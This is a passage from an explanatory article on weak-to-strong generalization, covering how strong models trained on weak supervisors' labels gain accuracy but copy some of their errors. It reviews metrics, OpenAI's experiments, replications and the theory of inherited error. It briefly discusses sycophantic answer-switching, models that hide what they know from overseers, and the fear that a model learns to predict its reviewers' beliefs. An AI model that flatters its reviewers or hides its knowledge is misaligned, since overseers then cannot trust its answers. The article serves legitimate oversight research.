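In the two-choice example, two models with independent errors and accuracies of 70% and 78.5% would both be right on 0.70 × 0.785 = 54.95% of the programs and both wrong on 0.30 × 0.215 = 6.45%, so their expected agreement is 61.4%. The student's observed agreement is 84.5%, so its CAPA is (0.845 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.614), or about 0.60. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as they would if their errors were independent, and the maximum is 1.

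| | Student | Careless student | Ceiling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.5% | 78.5% | 90% |
| PGR | 0.425 | 0.425 | 1 |
| Overall agreement | 84.5% | 63.5% | 75% |
| Agreement where supervisor is right | 95% | 80% | 96.4% |
| Agreement where supervisor is wrong | 60% | 25% | 25% |
| CAPA | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

CAPA gives different scores to the two students that have the same PGR. The calculation above uses only each model's final answer and has two options per question, so CAPA is identical to an older measure called error consistency. The measures differ when there are more options. Error consistency counts only whether both models are right or both are wrong, so two models that are always wrong in different ways get a perfect score. CAPA counts their different answers as disagreement. It also divides the expected agreement on wrong answers by the number of wrong options, which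 reduces the 6.45% above to 2.15% on a four-choice test.

The full version uses probabilities instead of final answers. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The result is the chance that they would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. A model that gives "faulty" 51% and one that gives it 49% count as similar, although their final answers are opposite. One drawback is that uncertainty lowers the score. Two identical models that give one answer 60% and the other 40% have an observed agreement of only 52%.

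CAPA assumes that independent models' mistakes are uncorrelated. When some questions are harder for every model, CAPA will be above 0 even without copying, as it is for the ceiling model in the table. It also has the same value whichever model was the supervisor. Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA before training to predict how much a student would gain, and found larger gains for less similar pairs. A researcher using CAPA as evidence of copying would need to measure how much it rises during training and compare that with the change in the ceiling model.

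### Changes during training

A student may learn the task first and the supervisor's errors later. To detect this, experimenters save versions of the student throughout training and score each against the correct answers. The best-versus-final gap is the student's highest accuracy minus its accuracy at the end of training. If the student in the example peaked at 82% before falling to 78.5%, the gap would be 3.5 points and its PGR would have fallen from 0.60 to 0.425.

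Ordinary overfitting happens when a model memorises examples it sees repeatedly. Burns and colleagues point out that a student can overfit to its supervisor before it has seen any example twice, because the supervisor's errors follow patterns that carry over to new examples. On their language tasks, stopping training at the best point instead of at the end raised PGR by about 15 percentage points.

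Real overseers couldn't choose that stopping point, because finding it requires the correct answers. Burns and colleagues call this "cheating" and use it only as a diagnostic. Overseers could instead stop training when the student best predicts the supervisor's labels on examples kept out of training, as EleutherAI did. But this also rewards the student for predicting the supervisor's mistakes.

The gap can overstate or understate imitation. Because accuracy scores fluctuate, the highest of many scores slightly overstates how good the student ever was. A student that learns the task and the errors at the same rate may have no gap, even if it ends up copying most of the errors. Accuracy can also fall because training has damaged some unrelated ability. If agreement on the supervisor's mistakes rises as accuracy falls, the student is probably learning the errors.

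### Adding the supervisor's opinion to the prompt

In another test, experimenters ask the student each question twice, once neutrally and once with somebody's answer added. The usual score is a switch rate, the share of initially correct answers that the student abandons for the wrong answer in the prompt. In the example, the student correctly disagrees with the supervisor on 120 programs. If the experimenters add the supervisor's verdict to those questions and the student switches to it on 48, the switch rate is 40%.

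This test measures how an already trained model reacts to an opinion, whereas Burns and colleagues trained students with the supervisor's label included in every question. The test does not count the 180 mistakes that the student already shares with its supervisor, because adding the supervisor's answer to those questions does not change the student's answer.

Some switching is also reasonable. Suppose the student assigns a 60% probability to a program being faulty, and is then told that a supervisor with 70% accuracy and independent errors judged it correct. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the program is faulty falls to (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7), or 39%, so the student should switch. If the student had started at 90%, the probability would fall only to 79%, and the student should keep its answer.

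Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, show how much this matters for the standard test. They gave four models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 families multiple-choice questions and varied who endorsed a plausible wrong answer in the prompt. The models followed a user's unsupported claim more often than a neutral third party's, but they followed apparently credible sources, such as an expert or a reference work, far more often than the user. The user's claim had about the same effect when the models were told that only an independent grader would see their answers, which is hard to explain if they are mainly trying to please the user.

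A low switch rate can also reflect stubbornness. In a test that included both helpful and harmful suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was less sycophantic by the usual measure, but it also made much less use of good evidence.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to isolate the effect of the user without needing correct answers. They ask a model for the probability of an outcome after telling it that a third party expects that outcome, then ask again with the user in the third party's place. Their measure is the difference in log odds:

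shift = log(p_user / (1 − p_user)) − log(p_third / (1 − p_third))

If the probability is 60% with the third party's opinion and 75% with the user's, the odds double from 1.5 to 3, and the shift is about 0.69. When the models stated their probabilities directly, the shifts ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for the smallest Llama model. An experimenter could use the same method to measure imitation of a supervisor by attributing the opinion to the supervisor instead of the user.

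A second BASIL measure compares the probability a model states with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's other stated probabilities. It checks whether adding the user's opinion increases the difference. This tests only whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, so a student that had fully absorbed its supervisor's beliefs could score perfectly and still be wrong.

### What can overseers measure without the correct answers?

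PGR requires correct answers both to train the ceiling model and to score all three models. Split agreement and the best-versus-final gap require them for scoring, as does the switch rate if it counts only switches away from correct answers. CAPA's observed agreement doesn't require them, but its expected agreement depends on how often each model is right. Overseers could not calculate any of these measures in full on tasks that humans cannot judge.

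What an expert can learn from checking a sample of answers depends on which answers are checked. In the example, the student and supervisor disagree on 155 programs. An expert who checked only those would find the student right on 120 and the supervisor right on 35. This is enough to calculate the student's gain of 85 programs, or 8.5 points, because the programs on which they agree affect both scores equally. But the expert would find none of the 180 mistakes they share. To find those, the expert would have to check programs on which the two agree, although these seem to need checking least.

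Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive an estimate from disagreement alone. They call the student's remaining error on the supervisor's labels the misfit, and prove that under certain conditions the student improves on the supervisor by at least that amount:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Intuitively, whatever the student fails to fit must be error. The proof uses squared error and assumes that the student finds the best fit to the labels, that it can represent the truth, and that it can learn any blend of two rules it can learn separately. The last assumption fails for yes-or-no verdicts. In the example, the misfit is 15.5 points but the gain is 8.5, because the student is wrong in 35 of its disagreements with the supervisor.

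*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) compares the main internal features that the student and supervisor use to represent their inputs. Its theory predicts that a student will copy errors involving features that the student represents well and the supervisor does not. The paper measures the overlap between what the supervisor's features leave out and what the student's features cover. This overlap can be computed without task labels, and it correlated strongly with student performance in experiments with 150 small transformers and 52 language models. It predicts which pairings of student and supervisor will do better, but not which answers are copied, and it isn't clear how anyone would obtain the equivalent features from a human supervisor.

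Peer prediction, a technique from economics, scores an answer by how well it helps to predict other answers. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapt to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a third model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing another's. The score is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

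and the source's total adds this up over all targets and experts. If seeing the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 40% to 80%, the source earns about 0.69. The reasoning is that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who fails to solve it cannot predict the better answer.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium with the highest expected payoff if all the models start from the same beliefs about how answers are related. If the group is large and diverse, this result can hold approximately without that assumption. But honest answers can still be false, and if every model in the group has learned the same supervisor's mistake, repeating it may help predict the others' answers. The score is better suited to detecting models that hide what they know than to finding errors they all believe.

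Li and Cai prove that there are cases where no amount of unlabelled data can settle whether a student has improved on its supervisor. In one of their examples, u, z and v are independent random values of +1 or −1, and the student can represent u and z but not v. The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z. The truth could be ½u + v, or it could be the exact opposite:

| Truth | Supervisor's mean squared error | Student's mean squared error |
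|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The inputs, the supervisor's labels and the student's answers are identical in both cases, but the student is worse than its supervisor in one and better in the other. Any method that uses only this information must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. Correct labels resolve the ambiguity. For the linear students that Li and Cai study, the number needed depends on how many relevant questions the unlabelled data leave unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. EleutherAI's researchers conclude that even when a model happens to generalise well, confirming this requires a signal more reliable than the ordinary human supervision it learned from.

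## What happened when weak models supervised strong ones?

Strong students usually end up more accurate than their weak supervisors, but they also learn some of the supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues observed both effects in the December 2023 OpenAI experiments that started this line of research. They also found that larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, the opposite of what the ceiling argument might suggest. Later experiments on open models have mostly confirmed the gain in accuracy on tasks with two possible answers. When students had to write out a solution, plain training on a weak model's answers sometimes left them no better than the supervisor, or worse.

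### How OpenAI set up the experiments

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor was therefore a small model from this family, not GPT-2 itself. None of the models had received the later training that turns a language model into a chat assistant.

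The experiments covered three kinds of task:

- The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. Burns and colleagues turned each into yes-or-no questions, for example by showing the model a question with one candidate answer and asking whether the answer was correct. They balanced the datasets so that guessing would give 50% accuracy.
- The chess puzzles came from the website Lichess. The model saw the moves leading up to a position and had to give the best next move.
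- In reward modelling, the model had to predict which of two chatbot responses a human rater had preferred. The comparisons were the ones OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

In reward modelling, the "correct" answer is simply the rater's choice. Even the ceiling model therefore learned from human judgments that could be mistaken.

To make the weak labels for the language and reward tasks, the experimenters split the training data in half. The small model learned from the correct answers to one half and then labelled the other half for the student. Its labels were probabilities, such as 70% for one answer, so the student could learn the supervisor's confidence as well as its top answer. For chess, the supervisor learned from 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 with only the move it gave the highest probability.

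The students trained on the language data twice, the chess data five times and the reward data once. On the language tasks, the experimenters kept the version of the student that best matched the supervisor's labels on examples outside the training set. They developed their methods on smaller models and about half of the language tasks, and reserved GPT-4 and the remaining tasks for the final tests.

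### How much did students improve on their supervisors?

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every combination of task and model size, but by very different amounts:

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR with a much weaker supervisor | above 0.2 | close to 0 | about 0.1 |
| PGR in the better cases | often above 0.5 | above 0.4 | almost never above 0.2 |
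| Effect of a larger student | PGR rises | PGR falls | PGR stays low |

On a typical language task, GPT-4 closed about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level supervisor. With the smallest supervisor, it closed about a quarter. Improving either model helped, so results were best when a large student learned from a fairly good supervisor.

On chess, students did well only when the supervisor was not much weaker. With the same supervisor, larger students closed a smaller share of the gap because their accuracy levelled off while the ceiling model's accuracy kept rising. Some students with very weak supervisors played worse than the same model without fine-tuning. PGR can hide this damage because it compares the student with its supervisor, not with the student's performance before fine-tuning.

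The reward modelling result matters most for current practice, because developers use reward models to train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They tested only how well the reward models predicted preferences, and did not train an assistant with them. It remained unclear why students did so much better on the language tasks than on reward modelling.

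### Evidence that students copied errors

The way accuracy changed during training is better evidence of imitation than the low PGRs are. In reward modelling, when the student was only slightly stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy usually rose throughout training. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the student had trained on every example once, apparently because the student was overfitting to the supervisor's errors.

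Using the correct answers to pick the best time to stop training raised PGR by only about 5 percentage points on reward modelling, compared with 15 on the language tasks. Real overseers could instead stop when the student best matched the supervisor's labels, but this gained only about 5 of those 15 points.

In reward modelling, students typically closed only a tenth of the gap, and stopping training early would still have left most of it open. Late overfitting therefore explains only a small part of the shortfall. The students may have learned some errors from the start, or may never have learned the task well.

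The other sign of copying, high agreement between student and supervisor, appeared on all three kinds of task and at all model sizes.

In another experiment, the researchers froze a student that had learned from weak labels and trained a simple linear classifier to read the correct answer from its internal activations. On a selection of language tasks, the classifier was right 78% of the time on average, noticeably more often than the student itself. The same kind of classifier reached only 72% on the original model, before it was trained on weak labels, while full fine-tuning on correct answers reached 82%. So training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations, even though the model often didn't give them. But the classifier was trained on correct answers, so overseers who lacked those answers could not have built it.

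### Why did larger students copy fewer mistakes?

Burns and colleagues found that, on questions the supervisor got wrong, larger students agreed with it less often than smaller ones, even though larger students have more capacity to learn its errors and the training rewards them for doing so. This was clearest on the language tasks, but overall agreement also fell with student size on chess and reward modelling.

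They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. Earlier research on distillation had also found it surprisingly hard to train one model to reproduce another's outputs. EleutherAI offers a compatible explanation in terms of probability. The labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but a pretrained student starts out favouring the truth over those rules.

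There is also a simpler reason to expect less agreement. Larger models know more, so they will tend to disagree with a supervisor's mistakes more often even if training pulls them towards those mistakes just as strongly. Consider two students and 100 questions that their supervisor gets wrong, with invented figures:

| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes the student shares with the supervisor | 70 | 55 |
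| Mistakes the student's ceiling model shares with the supervisor | 50 | 20 |
| Difference | 20 | 35 |

The larger student shares fewer mistakes, but it has lost more correct answers by training on weak labels. PGR offers a check on the actual results because it compares each student with its own ceiling. On the language tasks, PGR rose with student size, so larger students lost a smaller share of what they could have gained. On chess, both agreement with the supervisor and PGR fell, so a larger student can copy its supervisor less and still fall further short of its own ability.

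### Would a stronger model be as bad at copying people?

Burns and colleagues did not treat the falling agreement as a reason to expect future systems to behave safely. Those systems will probably predict people far better than these students predicted small models, so the trend with size could reverse.

The experiment that put the supervisor's label in every question is an extreme case, because copying took no skill. Plainly trained students had an average PGR of 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. A person's mistakes will rarely be that easy to copy. Still, the result shows that a strong student can lose almost all of its advantage when imitation is easy. The advantage in the main experiments may therefore have depended on imitation being hard. As one check, the researchers proposed having third graders supervise the strongest models.

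Their other main worry was that the students had already learned the tasks in pretraining, which may not be true of future systems. GPT-4's pretraining data very probably included questions like the simple science questions in SciQ, one of the language datasets. The pretraining data also included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well on many tasks as they did after fine-tuning on correct answers. Weak supervision may therefore have done little more than show the students which familiar task to do.

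An experiment with images partly addresses this worry. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label 40,000 pictures. The students were simple classifiers trained on these labels, using features from two stronger vision models. Those models had learned from unlabeled images, so they had never seen the classification task.

| Student's vision model | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | PGR |
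|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students outperformed AlexNet, so weak supervision can draw out an ability even when pretraining included no examples of the task. The stronger student was more accurate but closed less of its gap, as on chess. People easily recognise objects in photographs, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with superhuman abilities.

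### Repeating the experiment with open models

EleutherAI tried the method on models that anyone can download. The supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B, and the student was Llama 3 8B, which has sixteen times as many parameters. The student outperformed the supervisor on all 21 of the language datasets where there was a meaningful gap to close. By the team's rule of thumb that training compute grows with the square of model size, the student took about 250 times as much compute to train. OpenAI's models covered a far wider range, and a single pair of models cannot show what happens as students grow.

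Goel and colleagues used 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the same language tasks. Like EleutherAI in most of its runs, they used a modified training objective that reinforces the student's own confident answers. Neither set of results therefore exactly replicates OpenAI's plain fine-tuning, although EleutherAI found no convincing difference between the two objectives at this scale.

The gains were smaller on deliberately difficult tests. For *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues assembled questions about chat preferences, mathematics and code, and tried to exclude any that a model could answer from memory. They also removed telltale patterns and tested the student partly on data unlike its training data. Most existing methods reached a PGR of about 0.2. On chat preferences, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning these methods and got no higher than 0.23, which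 is not far above OpenAI's reward modelling results.

A team of AI agents found a training method that reached a PGR of 0.97 on the same chat data, so the low scores did not reflect a fixed limit. The student evidently had most of the ability it needed, but the ordinary methods had failed to bring it out.

### When students write out their answers

Most of these experiments used yes-or-no judgments or comparisons. When a weak model instead writes out a solution to a mathematics problem, the strong model learns from every step, so one wrong solution can give it faulty reasoning to copy.

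*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) used Gemma-2b, a model with about two billion parameters, as the supervisor. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the supervisor was right 25% of the time. A stronger model trained on all of the supervisor's solutions reached only about 29%, while a method that refined the data before training reached 60%. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the stronger model trained on unrefined data scored 10%, lower than its supervisor.

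*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) reports a similar failure for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did not outperform any of three weak supervisors on either of two mathematical datasets. In another task, models were trained on weak labels to adopt a persona. Their answers became substantially less accurate than before training, and poorer labels reduced accuracy more. The models had apparently learned the supervisor's mistakes along with its style.

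Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, measured how much of the gap larger students closed on the same two sets of mathematics problems:

| Supervisor and student | PGR on GSM8K | PGR on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek, 7B and 67B | 0.51 | 0.66 |

Both students had about nine times as many parameters as their supervisors, so the size ratio cannot explain the difference between the students' results. The lowest figure looks worse than it is because the Llama supervisor was already close to the ceiling on GSM8K. The published accuracies imply a gap of only about 5.6 points, of which the student recovered 0.4.

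Shi and colleagues blame overfitting to the supervisor's wrong solutions. When they trained the Llama student only on problems that the supervisor answered fairly consistently, its PGR on GSM8K rose to 0.99, which supports their explanation. Filtering has worked on other tasks too. In *Trust Functions* (2026), students learned only from the weak labels that a trained filter selected as trustworthy. The paper reports that these students matched, and sometimes outperformed, models trained on correct answers in tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games.

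*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) points out that training a strong model to match a weak model's word probabilities limits how good the strong model can become. Some recent methods for reasoning try to avoid this limit by comparing the weak model before and after reinforcement learning and transferring only the change. The strong model can then learn what improved the weak model without also learning to reason like it. *Allspark* (2026) describes several methods of this kind.

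### Agents whose attempts get a score

A weak supervisor can demonstrate a multi-step agent task by attempting it. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in three simulated environments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*. The agents bought products in WebShop, did science experiments in ScienceWorld and performed household tasks in AlfWorld.

The supervisor was a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, and the student had 13 billion. The supervisor first learned from expert demonstrations, then attempted each task several times. The researchers merged attempts that began with the same actions into a tree, whose branches showed where a good attempt parted from a bad one. In their most successful method, a search algorithm picked a high-scoring path through the tree, and the student learned to follow it. The average rewards were:

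| | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Strong model trained on expert demonstrations | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Student trained on the supervisor's best paths | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Ceiling model | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |
| PGR, calculated from these rewards | 0.88 | 1.08 | 0.89 |

The ceiling model learned from expert demonstrations and then from comparisons between those demonstrations and its own attempts. The student came close to the ceiling model on two tasks and surpassed it on the third. Plain fine-tuning did much worse in mathematics.

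But the environment, not the weak model, scored each attempt, so the student could learn from a failed attempt without mistaking it for a success. In the code reviewer's case, the equivalent would be a weak programmer writing programs that a reliable test marks. The result shows that a weak model can supply useful experience to a stronger one, but we learn much less from it about overseers who must judge the outcome themselves and sometimes get it wrong.

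### Has the size trend held?

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) tested its own method on measures of alignment and found that larger students generally gained more. But a 7-billion-parameter student gained less from a 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor than from one its own size. *EnsemW2S* (2025) tested whether students could generalise from easy questions to hard ones. When GPT-2 supervised GPT-2 XL or larger models, the students did not improve, even after the researchers made the weak models more accurate. Ye and colleagues also found that a better supervisor helped. On WebShop, Llama 3 8B scored 65.3 when it learned from a 13-billion-parameter model's attempts and 63.7 when it learned from a 7-billion-parameter model's.

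Larger students may also be less well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is a poorer guide to how often they are right. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found that they tended to be so in experiments with the Pythia and GPT-2 model families.

Evidence for the narrower finding, that larger students repeat fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, still comes mainly from OpenAI's own models. Later work has mostly measured accuracy and PGR, which don't distinguish errors the student copied from errors it made on its own. The trend therefore has little independent support, though no direct test has contradicted it.

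*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) provides stronger evidence that the amount of training data matters. In its experiments, students learned to predict text from a teacher's probabilities, using between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens, or pieces of text. Students larger than their teacher could outperform it, but only when data was limited. With enough data, their predictions worsened again until they matched the teacher's, as expected from the ceiling argument.

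*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reaches a related conclusion in a simplified mathematical model, where the student's advantage depends on having an intermediate number of the teacher's labels. OpenAI's students may have resisted their supervisors' errors partly because their training stopped early on this curve. They had also already learned from human text, while the students in the distillation experiments learned language itself from the teacher. That prior knowledge holds a student back from copying, so it may need many more labels before it matches a weak supervisor.

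## Which supervisor errors do students copy, and which do they correct?

Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of a supervisor's errors matters by holding the error rate fixed and changing only which answers were wrong. For simple models, later theory shows exactly how much of a supervisor's error a student inherits.

### Same error rate, different patterns

Burns and colleagues first built a case where the student could reproduce its supervisor perfectly. They ran the SciQ science questions through a mid-sized model and recorded its internal activations, a long list of numbers for each question. The supervisors and the student were all linear classifiers, but each supervisor used only the first part of the list. The student used the whole list, so it could match any supervisor by ignoring the numbers that supervisor didn't use. The supervisors learned from the correct answers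 to 10,000 questions and then labelled another 13,000 for the student.

The student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor. On new questions, it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, a sign that they shared mistakes. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because the student was trained on a limited number of labels and with a light penalty on large weights.

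The researchers then flipped some of the correct answers at random until these labels were as accurate as the supervisors' had been. This time the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. Random errors also change how often the student agrees with its labels. If 70% of the labels are right and the student is right 90% of the time, it will match about 66% of such labels on new questions (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), which is less than the labels' accuracy.

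A third experiment mixed the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some labels from a supervisor that used the first 300 numbers. The student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so its accuracy was roughly what the supervisor's had been before the flips.

This result suggests that adding noise to the labels doesn't hide a supervisor's habits from the student. Burns and colleagues also added noise when training their language models. It made students worse at reproducing the weak labels, especially early in training, but did not improve their final accuracy.

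They also fine-tuned language models on several artificial sets of labels, all with the same error rate as a real weak supervisor. In one set they flipped the answers to the longest questions, and in another the shortest. In a third they flipped the answers to the questions the ceiling model was least sure of, and in a fourth those it got right with the most confidence. PGR varied enormously between the sets.

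Students also overfitted much faster when the errors fell on the longest questions than when they came from a real weak model. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. "Reverse the answer if the question is long" is a very short rule, much like the code reviewer's habit of never testing large numbers.

Burns and colleagues point out that anyone can get impressive results by choosing errors that are easy for the student to correct, such as random ones. The success of oversight depends on how human errors are structured, which these experiments don't measure.

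### When the question contains the supervisor's answer

In the experiment that put the supervisor's label in every question, Burns and colleagues ended each prompt with "I think this is {weak_label}. What do you think?" They replaced the placeholder with "correct" or "incorrect" to match the weak supervisor's prediction.

They trained students in two ways. One was plain fine-tuning on the labels. The other added a confidence loss, which reinforces the student's own confident answers. The average PGR was:

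| | Original tasks | Supervisor's answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

The confidence loss had been by far the better method on the original tasks. It still helped on several tasks here, but on average it closed less than 5% of the gap. So a method that works well when students find their supervisors hard to imitate may work badly when imitation is easier.

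The experiment is weaker evidence of how easily a model could copy a person. Here the stated opinion always matched the label, so training reliably rewarded imitation. A model would sometimes mispredict a human reviewer's verdict, so its training would reward imitation less reliably. Human supervisors are probably harder to imitate than the supervisor in this experiment but easier than those in the original tasks, where the students were poor at imitation.

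The students may also have learned the rule "repeat the opinion at the end of the prompt", which they can follow without learning any of the supervisor's mistakes. In a future system, we fear instead that the model itself will predict what its reviewers believe. That prediction would be harder to remove than an opinion in the prompt, which developers could delete before using the model.

### The geometry of inherited error

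Charikar and colleagues use a geometric argument to link misfit to improvement, and the same argument shows why a student discards some errors and keeps others. Suppose answers are numbers, such as essay marks, and error is the average squared difference between two sets of answers.

We can treat each possible way of marking all the essays as a point in space, where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their marks. The correct marks are the point f, the supervisor's marks are w, and the student's are s. The student can reach only some points, because its marks must be a function of the features it uses to represent an essay. Training on unlimited labels from the supervisor moves the student to the reachable point closest to w. The squared distance between s and w is then called the misfit.

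The supervisor's error splits into three terms, where E stands for the average over essays:

E(w − f)² = E(w − s)² + E(s − f)² + 2E(w − s)(s − f)

The first term on the right is the misfit and the second is the student's error. If the third is never negative, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. To prove that it isn't, Charikar and colleagues assume that the student can reach f, and that it can reach any blend of two points it can reach separately. It could then move a small fraction t of the way from s towards f. But s is already as close to w as the student can get, so the move cannot bring it closer:

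E(w − s − t(f − s))² ≥ E(w − s)²

Multiplying this out and dividing by t gives

2E(w − s)(s − f) + tE(f − s)² ≥ 0

As t shrinks to zero, the second term disappears and leaves the third term of the first equation, which therefore cannot be negative.

In the simplest case, the student can reach only the points on a horizontal line. The correct marks are at the origin, and the supervisor is one unit along and two units up. The supervisor's error is its squared distance from the origin, 1 + 4 = 5. The closest point the student can reach is directly below the supervisor, one unit from the origin, so the student's error is 1 and the misfit, its squared distance from the supervisor, is 4. If the supervisor is instead two units along and one unit up, its error is still 5, but the student's is 4.

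The student copies only the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent, and it copies that part in full. A more capable student has a richer set of features, which lets it represent the truth but may also let it represent the supervisor's mistakes. A model that cannot represent the idea of a program failing only on large numbers can't learn the code reviewer's blind spot as such, but it can't learn to find the fault either. The ideal student can represent the truth but not its supervisor's errors. A student that can represent everything has a misfit of zero and copies the supervisor exactly, as in the ceiling argument.

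In practice, the student may be unable to represent the true function exactly, and it is trained on a finite number of labels. Charikar and colleagues prove that their inequality still holds approximately under these conditions, with extra terms that shrink as the student's features improve and the number of labels grows.

Li and Cai give the exact result for a student that can reach every point on a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The student's error is the inherited part plus a floor, the error it would have after learning from correct labels. With a floor of 2, the two cases above become:

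| Supervisor's error within reach | Supervisor's error out of reach | Student's error, no floor | Student's error, floor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

In the last case, the student is worse than its supervisor, whose error is 5. A student improves on its supervisor only if the supervisor error it discards is larger than the student's own error floor.

### Choosing between several supervisors

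With more than one supervisor, it seems natural to use the most accurate or give the accurate ones more weight. Li and Cai prove that this can go badly wrong. Suppose supervisor A has an error of 3, all within the student's reach. Supervisor B has an error of 5, of which only 1 is within reach. Their errors are uncorrelated, both overall and in the part the student inherits, and the student has no floor. It can learn from either supervisor or from a weighted average of their labels:

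| Source of labels | Error of the labels | Error of the student |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 3 | 3 |
| B only | 5 | 1 |
| 5/8 A and 3/8 B, the most accurate mix | 1.88 | 1.31 |
| 1/4 A and 3/4 B, the best mix for the student | 3 | 0.75 |

Supervisor B is less accurate than the other supervisor, but students trained on its labels do better. They also do better than students trained on the most accurate labels that could be made from both supervisors' labels.

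Li and Cai show that in extreme cases, the student's error above its floor can be any number of times larger when it learns from the most accurate mix of supervisors than when it learns from the mix that is best for the student. Knowing how the supervisors' errors correlate doesn't solve this problem. If there is enough room both for errors that the student's features can represent and for errors they can't, supervisor errors with the same sizes and correlations can lead to any student error from the floor up to the floor plus the error of the labels.

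Choosing the supervisor that the student improves on most is no better a rule. In the example, that would mean choosing B alone, where the student's error is 4 points lower than its supervisor's. The best mix produces a better student, even though that student improves on its supervisor by only 2.25 points. A large improvement can mean that the supervisor made many errors that the student happened not to copy.

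In a simulation, Li and Cai ranked supervisors by their accuracy and by their value to the student. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.70 when the errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. Li and Cai do not establish how often real supervisors behave like this.

A developer cannot always find the best mix by collecting more questions and comparing the answers. Li and Cai show this with an example in which two opposite truths look identical in unlabelled data. They add a second supervisor, whose labels are −2u + z − v. The student learns best from a mix that is five-eighths the first supervisor's labels under one truth and three-eighths under the other. An even mix adds 0.25 to the best achievable error in both cases, and no method can guarantee a smaller increase without correct labels.

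Comparing supervisors reveals only how their errors differ. If all of them are wrong in the same way, the shared error cancels out of every comparison, but it still affects which mix is best for the student.

With five supervisors, a developer would need to estimate at most four quantities about the truth from correct labels. The expected loss from choosing the wrong mix is then roughly proportional to the number of quantities divided by the number of correct labels.

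Such a check can miss rare cases. If one program in 1,000 has a particular fault, a random sample of 400 programs has a 67% chance of containing no program with that fault. Li and Cai show that, for this reason, a supervisor's errors on rare inputs can leave a large loss even when the average statistics look harmless.

### When copying a mistake costs accuracy

Squared error suits marks better than yes-or-no verdicts. For classification, *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) describes another way a student can correct its supervisor. It depends on the student giving similar answers to similar examples.

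The supervisor was a crude rule for deciding whether a film review was positive. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurred more often, and left all other reviews unlabelled. A student that only counts words could learn this rule perfectly and would then repeat all its mistakes.

Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a model that represents sentences by their meaning. Suppose a negative review says "an incredible waste of time". The rule labels it positive because of the word "incredible", but would correctly label the same review negative if it said "a horrible waste of time". A student that treats the two versions alike cannot copy the mistake on the first without getting the second wrong, which increases its training loss.

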